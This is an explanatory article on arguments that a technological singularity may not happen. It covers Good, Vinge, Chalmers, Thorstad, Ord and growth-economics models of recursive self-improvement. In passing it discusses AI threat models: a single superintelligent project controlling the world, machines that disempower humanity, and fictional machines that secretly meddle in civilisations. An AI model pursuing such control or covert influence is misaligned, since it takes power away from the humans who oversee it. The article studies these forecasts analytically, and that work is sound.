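# Why the technological singularity might not happen: arguments and fictional accounts

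## The singularity claim and the points at which it can fail

The technological singularity is a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) in which machines take over the work of designing machines. Each generation would build a more capable one, until there are minds so far beyond human ability that nobody today can predict what they will do. The forecast has two main sources. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described the event he expected it to bring about in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Objections to the process often don't apply to the event, and objections to the event often don't apply to the process.

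### A process and its supposed result

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, on principles he declined to guess at.

In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control",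 a condition later writers often cut.

In an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He called this event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". AI was only one of the routes to superhuman intelligence he described. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI.

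Vinge's event could therefore happen without Good's process, if biologists produced superhuman people and no machine ever designed another. An intelligence explosion might also occur without Vinge's event, if it reached a limit after a few rounds and left machines cleverer than people in a world that people could still understand.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three terms. The singularity is the hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion is the process, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that drives that process. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, whether a system alters itself or builds a successor.

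Not everyone keeps to this. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "singularity" for Good's explosion itself, and he mentions a much stricter sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The arithmetic behind the strict sense is simple. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work that their designers put in, and suppose the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

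$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Singular growth is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Super-exponential growth is a broader category that includes any growth that eventually overtakes every exponential curve, whether or not it reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers grants that physics rules out a literal infinity, but he claims that speed and intelligence might rise towards the physical limits, and he sees little reason to think the human brain is anywhere near them.

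### Five steps

The whole forecast, from the first AI researcher to a remade world, needs at least five things to be true.

1. AI becomes able to do AI research. Vinge himself later gave a talk on how the singularity might fail to happen, and he imagined futures in which the software never gets this far. The novelist Charles Stross, in an essay against the singularity, also doubts that the human-like AI with which the story starts is on its way. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 of how far AI speeds up AI research bear on this step directly.

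2. Better AI makes better AI. A system can improve at many tasks without improving at the particular task of designing its successor. The same measurements are the main evidence here.

3. The gains outrun the rising difficulty. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further unit of effort may yield less than the last (diminishing returns). An input that nobody can speed up may also hold back everything else (a bottleneck). Compute, the processing power that people use to train, run and experiment on AI systems, is an obvious candidate. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of the forecast have given too little reason to believe in the growth they assume. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, looks at generation time, which is how long one full round of improvement takes.

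4. Nobody stops the process. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* people forbid it or police it, and the pauses of 2026 are a real if much weaker relative. The machines might also stop it themselves. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI would have reason to decline to improve itself, partly because its successor might end up with different goals (goal drift).

5. The resulting minds use their power to expand and remake the world. The transcension and aestivation hypotheses, two proposals about advanced civilisations, give reasons for non-expansion: such a civilisation might turn inward, or wait. The machines in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* and in the film *Her* withdraw from human company. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels the machines stay and run the society that their humans live in. They also meddle in less advanced civilisations, often in secret, but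 stop short of simply taking them over. That is restraint in the use of power, and only a distant relative of non-intervention, which would mean leaving less advanced beings largely to run their own affairs.

The forecast is true only if all five steps hold, so a critic needs to refute just one. If someone gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole forecast has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Those numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a forecast can be more likely false than true even when each step is likely.

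However, the outcome depends greatly on which step fails. If step 1 fails, the world contains nothing much stranger than good software. If only step 5 fails, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion has still happened in full, superhuman minds exist, Vinge's human era may well be over, and people depend on the restraint of something they cannot understand.

### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Chalmers turned the first three steps into a formal argument and made the fourth a condition of it. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument's premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before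 long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is much looser than Vinge's.

He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on an "extendible method", his term for a method that its users can easily improve. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because having better sex does not lead to more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning are extendible, because programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm once they have it.

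The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise, which in turn depends on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th generation. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total improvement approaches a limit of about 21 per cent.

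Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person was small on a cosmic scale but let him design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive at best. It shows that a small advantage can produce a very large gain once, but not that such gains continue round after round as the problems get harder.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thinks the prospects of a full singularity may largely depend on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching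 activity, so superteachers would train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because pupils' brains have limits and a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Good's argument has the same form, so if it is sound, something specific to designing AI must make it so.

Every premise, and the conclusion, carries the words "absent defeaters". A sceptical account of one of his talks on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, glosses this as the absence of anything that may get in the way, which would make the argument nearly empty. Chalmers rules that reading out in the paper. A defeater is "anything that prevents intelligent systems (human or artificial) from manifesting their capacities" to create intelligent systems. The capacity has to be there, and something has to keep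 it from being used. He divides defeaters in two:

- situational defeaters, which are unfavourable circumstances such as disasters and shortages of resources;
- motivational defeaters, which are disinclination (nobody wants to build the next system) and active prevention (somebody blocks it).

Chalmers classes diminishing returns as "structural obstacles" rather than putting them on the list, along with upper limits on intelligence and the possibility that humans are not clever enough to start the process. This affects which objections count against his premises. If Thorstad is right about growth, Chalmers's third premise is in doubt, whereas a permanent worldwide ban on AI research would prevent a singularity even if all his premises were true.

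Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a circumstance that blocks a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He says the difference will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters to anyone who thinks compute or energy is the real bottleneck, because on the first reading he has already conceded their point. However, he says that foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of AI+.

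Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he is not confident that they will appear and doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop such research, because stopping would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. Vinge had made the same argument about laws against thinking machines. The outcome also depends on the machines' values. Chalmers expects that if the first AI+ greatly values building greater AI+, the explosion will probably go ahead. If a system with that value comes later, other AI+ systems may hold the explosion back.

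His argument stops at AI++, before step 5. *The Singularity* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, distinguishes intelligence from power, the capacity to act in the world, and notes that a system might have a great deal of intelligence but little power. Remaking the world takes both power and the wish to use it, and Good's reasoning doesn't show that the system would have either.

### Never, not soon, slower, unnoticed

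People who deny that there will be a singularity can mean at least four things, and their readers often hear the wrong one.

The strongest claim is that the singularity will never happen, and few critics argue for it. Vinge sketched a scenario in which single neurons compute far more than most researchers assume, so that the hardware of 1992 falls short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complicated design work, and no machine would ever wake up. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

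A reason to think the singularity will not happen soon may not be a reason to think it never will. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which refuted Good's date but not his argument. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. When the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was far from human level, Chalmers answered that this might count against forecasts of years or decades but did little against a forecast of centuries.

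Other critics accept that machines will keep improving and deny only that the improvement will be explosive. This is the "slower than claimed" objection, and the economist Robin Hanson's exchange with Chalmers shows why speed matters. Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to vastly greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Without rapid improvement, there is little left to argue about. There is also much less to fear, because people and institutions have time to adjust.

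The last possibility is that the singularity happens and we hardly notice. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion would be visible from outside or from inside. If everything in a world speeds up by the same factor, its inhabitants have nothing to measure the change against. Chalmers thinks that some processes would stay slow enough to serve as a clock, and that outsiders would see side effects, though probably not the whole explosion. We might also hardly notice if machines surpassed human intelligence and then left.

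Showing that progress will be slow does not show that it will stop, and refuting the claim that the singularity will never happen does not show that it will happen soon.

### Why novels come into it

Science fiction writers ran into this problem when plotting their stories. Vinge reports that writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to extrapolate from real technology, came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years away, but now their own extrapolations placed it in the near future, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to beings other than humans. A novelist who wants recognisable people in the far future has to explain why superhuman minds have not appeared, or why they have left people alone. Several have put more work into that explanation than philosophers have into theirs. Chalmers's paper only names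 "active prevention", for example, while a novelist has to decide who does the preventing and what happens to people who cheat.

A story of this kind can show that an explanation is coherent, but it is not evidence that the explanation is true, because the author decides how the machines behave. Novelists also have a reason to favour explanations that leave humans with something to do, whether or not those explanations are true. Chalmers observes that very few of the works that come up in discussions of the singularity involve a recursive explosion. John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which humans under alien attack build machines that design ever smarter machines, comes closest. Chalmers finds less of this recursion in Vinge's own fiction than one might expect. Most of the other works simply feature a very clever machine, so a reader learns nothing from them about steps 2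 and 3.

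## David Thorstad's case that the growth assumption lacks support

Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that design ability grows at least in step with intelligence. His commentators largely passed over it, but Thorstad challenges it directly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, both of which other sceptics dispute. He denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to produce a singularity.

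Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working-paper version. In the published abstract he calls them "undersupported", a weaker charge, because a claim can lack support and still be true. But he hasn't really given up the stronger charge, since he also writes in the published paper that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. Much of the dispute about the paper is over how he gets from a lack of support to falsity.

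### What has to grow, and how far

Thorstad formulates the hypothesis in three parts. The first specifies a quantity, the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. The second is that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. The third is that the growth will end in a break in human history, after which machines several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people control what happens to us.

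Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for a singularity. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years at one doubling every two years. Most defenders of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

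"Sustained" refers to how far the growth goes, not how many years it lasts. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So a defender of the growth assumption has to show that AI's improvement will keep accelerating through several factors of ten, not just that it is accelerating today.

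### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he thinks it is an extraordinary claim that machines will exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations suggest it, would not be enough. He explains in a footnote that "extraordinary" means having a low prior probability, or being unlikely before any evidence is considered. This argument gives readers who don't already find the hypothesis unlikely no reason to do so, so his case depends mostly on the other four reasons.

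Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

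His main example is computer chips. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of their paper, says that semiconductor research productivity was falling by about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held only because the industry kept adding people and money.

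Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also face diminishing returns. He accepts that they would cope better than humans with the volume of existing knowledge, which is one reason human research slows down, but new ideas would still get harder to find. He adds that even defenders of the hypothesis, such as Tom Davidson and David Roodman, build diminishing returns into their models. However, this concedes less than it seems to, because growth can still accelerate in those models.

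His third reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a computation can't be sped up, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations, which are unlikely to all suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

The sharpest objections to this came from the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that spends heavily on reducing risks from AI. Commenting on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, calebp argued that the inputs to AI can substitute for one another. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use compute to generate more. RobertM asked in another comment why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman chess and Go programs. Calebp's objection is stronger, because Thorstad's argument is about speed,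 and chess and Go show only that people eventually got past the bottlenecks in those games. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 address how far researchers can substitute for scarce compute.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Engineers have to push more and more energy through each circuit without overheating it, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. He expects every route to better AI to run into such limits eventually. That is surely true, but he doesn't estimate where the limits lie, and a limit a million times above the human level would not help his case. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complain more generally in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that people who argue from physical limits seldom say how much acceleration those limits would still allow.

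Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, and Thorstad thinks anyone who believes that should explain what "intelligent" means.

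This is a good demand, but it applies to his evidence too. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten. When a rating rises linearly, the odds of winning therefore grow exponentially. Whether the machines improved linearly or exponentially depends on which scale we use, and we can't tell from the games which one tracks intelligence. Thorstad invites defenders to propose a better measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. He mentions one possible definition, from the AI researcher François Chollet, who had published an essay against the intelligence explosion in 2017. Two years later, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By that definition,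 a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games may not be very intelligent.

### The defences by Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad claims that the five reasons set a standard for defenders of the singularity to meet, and that the two leading philosophical defences don't meet it. He does not claim that the reasons make a singularity impossible.

Thorstad calls Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person the observational argument, and he mainly objects that it is a single observation. It also comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then.

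He also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they designed no computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis purely in terms of design ability, but the example would no longer support it, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

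Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He starts from an equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion needs a long period in which optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low.

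Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some describe plausible improvements but give no reason to think that the gains would continue all the way to superintelligence. Engineers could probably simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or buy faster hardware. But the Library of Congress, for example, contains only knowledge that humanity already has. Other reasons restate the hope behind the hypothesis, as when Bostrom suggests that one clever software insight might be all that is missing.

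Bostrom's remaining argument appeals to history. If optimisation power rises in step with intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives only exponential growth. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for each further unit of intelligence. He bases this on Moore's law and advances in software, which he takes to show that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since chip research needed an eighteenfold increase, and that capacity is not intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's equation would not give even exponential growth.

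The first half of that reply is weaker than it looks. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose by a factor of about three million, while research effort rose by a factor of 18. Each doubling took more effort, but the effort per additional unit of density fell more than 100,000-fold, and Bostrom's equation uses units. Correcting his history of hardware therefore leaves his hyperbola almost intact. Thorstad needs the second half of the reply, that intelligence doesn't keep pace with hardware, and his support for it is the evidence about chess and weather forecasts.

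### The reply from growth economics

Erdil and Besiroglu show that accelerating growth can coexist with strongly diminishing returns to research. They use a standard type of growth model, in which output depends on technology and on a stock of machines:

$$Y = AK^{\beta}$$

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines, which here includes computers that do people's work. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output with the same technology. Technology improves through research, but ever more slowly. On an estimate for the US economy taken from Bloom and colleagues, *A* rises in the long run with research effort to the power of only 0.32, so doubling the effort raises *A* by about 25 per cent.

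If AI can replace human workers, including researchers, and β is 1, then doubling the economy's machines also doubles its research effort. The extra machines multiply output by 2 and the better technology multiplies it by 1.25, for a total of 2.5. The economy then has 2.5 times as much to invest, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, and it occurs whenever β and the research exponent add up to more than 1. With a research exponent of 0.32, any β above 0.68 is enough. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

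The result depends on AI that can substitute for people in most or all work, and on society allowing it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, defining explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. They warn that regulation or shortages of land, energy and capital might prevent it, and that they are extending economic models well beyond tested conditions.

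Jaime Sevilla cited their paper against Thorstad on 22 May 2024, in the discussion under Harris's summary. Thorstad replied that afternoon that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, because a defender can always strengthen the growth assumptions to compensate. He said diminishing returns were one of his five reasons for doubting the growth assumption, and that he was asking for a positive argument strong enough to overcome all five. This describes Thorstad's paper accurately, but Sevilla was offering a positive argument, and it differs from the two that Thorstad's paper examines at length.

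When Sevilla pressed the point, Thorstad replied that his paper was about "the technological singularity, not the economic singularity", and that economists generally regard the idea of an economic singularity as fringe. Matthew Barnett saw no real distinction, since economists think technology is the main cause of long-run growth. Harris was closer to Thorstad, arguing that AI that could do every job might make the economy grow explosively, but that a further argument would be needed to show that such AI could also overpower us.

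The growth model leaves a real gap, because the *number* of workers explodes but none of them has to be smarter than a person. A commenter on an earlier *Summary* by Nicholas Kruus accepted this but argued that it makes little practical difference. If AI does orders of magnitude more intellectual work than all of humanity, much of what people expect from a singularity follows, whether or not any single machine is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

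The same commenter disputed the burden of proof, arguing that world economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run on some estimates, including Roodman's, and that "this pattern will approximately continue" is hardly an extraordinary hypothesis. Thorstad, in the discussion under Harris's summary, called it "deeply misleading" to describe accelerating growth as the historical norm. He thinks the economy has moved from slower to faster modes of growth, but that growth did not accelerate within any of them. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounds very much like acceleration.

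Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the data for the distant past can reasonably be disputed, but their account explains both why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more ideas. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed in the richer countries, and economic growth stopped accelerating. If investment can increase the number of AI workers as food once increased the number of people, the old pattern could resume. The extraordinary part of the claim is therefore that AI will be able to replace human labour, including researchers. Anyone who accepts that has much less reason to dismiss accelerating growth as a wild hypothesis, although growth may still be much slower than Bostrom's 18 months implies.

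### Weaker versions of the hypothesis

Some defenders have since stopped insisting on the extreme version. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of Forethought Research, respond to Thorstad and other critics. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is supported by much better arguments and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model.

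When Kirk-Giannini posted the paper online, a critic objected to its default assumption that doubling the effective compute doubles the amount of AI research effort. The critic argued that each human researcher brings new ideas and a different background, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies can retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies of a talented engineer would each be worth about as much as the original, but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Neither had direct evidence, because nobody had yet run such a company. The economic argument also depends on additional AI workers being worth about as much as the earlier ones.

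*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a later philosophical assessment from the AI & Humanity Lab, takes a position between the two camps. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

Thorstad would say that retreating to a claim of slower growth makes catastrophe harder to argue for. In Bostrom's argument, a single project improves so fast that nobody can catch it, and it ends up controlling the world. If growth is slower, rivals can compete with the leader and people have time to react. A defender then has to explain how less powerful machines could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad doesn't think anyone has yet done so in enough detail.

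The weaker version does, however, avoid an older objection that Thorstad never raises, which is that the idea of a singularity is anthropocentric. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made this objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (February 2016). As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises it, believers often put the threshold for rapid self-improvement around the human level, and it is not clear why that level should be special. This was one of Walsh's six arguments against the singularity, some of which, such as diminishing returns, overlap with Thorstad's. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, went through all six and reached conclusions similar to Walsh's, but leaned more towards the singularity happening.

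In the discussion under Harris's summary, RobertM answered that people must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design anything cleverer than themselves, so the threshold would naturally lie near us. He offered no evidence for this. *Rebooting the Singularity* avoids the problem by dating the start of rapid progress from when AI can contribute to AI research. Walsh's objection still has some force against Chalmers, whose premises start from human-level AI, but little against a threshold that a system could cross while remaining far worse than us at most other things.

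## Toby Ord's argument from the time each round of improvement takes

Thorstad argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect hyperbolic growth in machine intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that each AI system improves enormously on the one before, and asks how long each one takes to build. He proves that if improvement comes in separate rounds, capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero. He thinks this is highly unlikely, but that AI progress could become dangerously fast even if rounds don't shrink in this way, so his objection is much narrower than Thorstad's.

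### The exponent in the usual models

Recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly start from one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *dA/dt* is the rate at which it improves, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *r* determines how much a better AI speeds up the next improvement. When *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement, which gives exponential growth. When *r* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. When *r* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the rate, and *A* grows hyperbolically toward a vertical asymptote.

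If *A* starts at 1 and at first improves by 0.5 a year, the equation gives these values:

| *r* | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |
| ½ | 1.56 | 2.18 | 12.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 148 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | (infinite at year 2) |

The four curves are hard to tell apart in the first year. An exponent only slightly above 1 also leads to infinity, but it can take a long time. With the same starting values and an *r* of 1.1, the asymptote is 20 years away.

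Economists get *r* from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ stands for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people working at once make only twice as much progress, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. β stands for how much harder ideas get to find, the effect behind Thorstad's figures on chips and drugs. (Erdil and Besiroglu use the same letter for something else.) With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero rules out even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population had.

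Automation matters because software can then supply the labour. If AI does all the research, *L* equals *C* × *A*, where *C* is the compute available to run the AI researchers and *A* is now the efficiency with which they use it. Putting this in place of *L* and holding *C* constant gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

so *r* = 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by 74 per cent, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas cuts it by 29 per cent. The growth rate ends up 23 per cent higher than before, and it rises again with the next doubling.

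*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines *r* as λ/β instead. The threshold is still 1, but the example above has an *r* of 1.3 by Ord's definition and 1.6 by this one. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Like Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this one increases the number of workers without making any of them more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) illustrates the problem with an odd implication of the usual model, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound,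 since an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But if no number of students can replace Radford, the model may exaggerate what a larger workforce achieves, in which case the labour explosion isn't a lower bound.

The equation also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if extra labour is a poor substitute for scarce compute, growth explodes only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off the explosion without help from AI.

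### Improvement in rounds

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, with each discovery speeding up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can contribute. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound takes time to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second at a distance of 30 metres. Steps that short rarely matter, but a round of AI improvement can take months or years.

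The length of a round is its generation time. Suppose every round takes a year. By any given date only finitely many rounds have finished, and each has added a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the gains are. For example, a system might start with a capability of 1 and add the square of its current capability in each round. Its capability would be 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, over three million. If the same rule operated continuously, capability would be infinite after one year.

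Shorter rounds don't change this if they have a minimum length, because the system can never grow faster than it would if every round were that short. An asymptote needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's "Singularity Theorem" states that growth in rounds is singular if it meets two conditions, and only then:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
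- Capability rises without bound, so that it eventually passes every finite level.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model in 1985 that meets both. In it, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, so each round takes half as long as the last, as in the series behind Chalmers's strict sense of "singularity", and all the rounds end within 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double each round. If successive generations run at 1, 4, 9 and 16 times the original speed, the rounds last 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and 1.5 months, and the infinite series takes about 3.3 years. If the speeds are only 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the original, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

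The size of the gains hardly matters to the theorem, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum is infinite. Each round multiplies capability *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Starting from 1, capability is a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years, yet there is no asymptote. In the second, rounds shrink slightly faster, so that the *n*th lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years, and it adds only 1/*n* to capability. This growth is singular and reaches infinity after about 101 years, but after 64 years capability has risen by only about 100. Anyone worried about AI should therefore be far more worried by the first kind of growth, even though it has no singularity.

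### Whether rounds have a minimum length

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software around the model that organises its work, in seconds. But that changes only a small part of the system, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. AI might greatly shorten each of these times and still reach a minimum.

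He offers this as a judgement and doesn't estimate the minimum. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why there might be one. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Some calculations in AI training must also wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but finishing a single experiment sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips.

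Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, does not claim that this rules out an explosion. If the technology for dividing up research improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or there may only be faster exponential growth.

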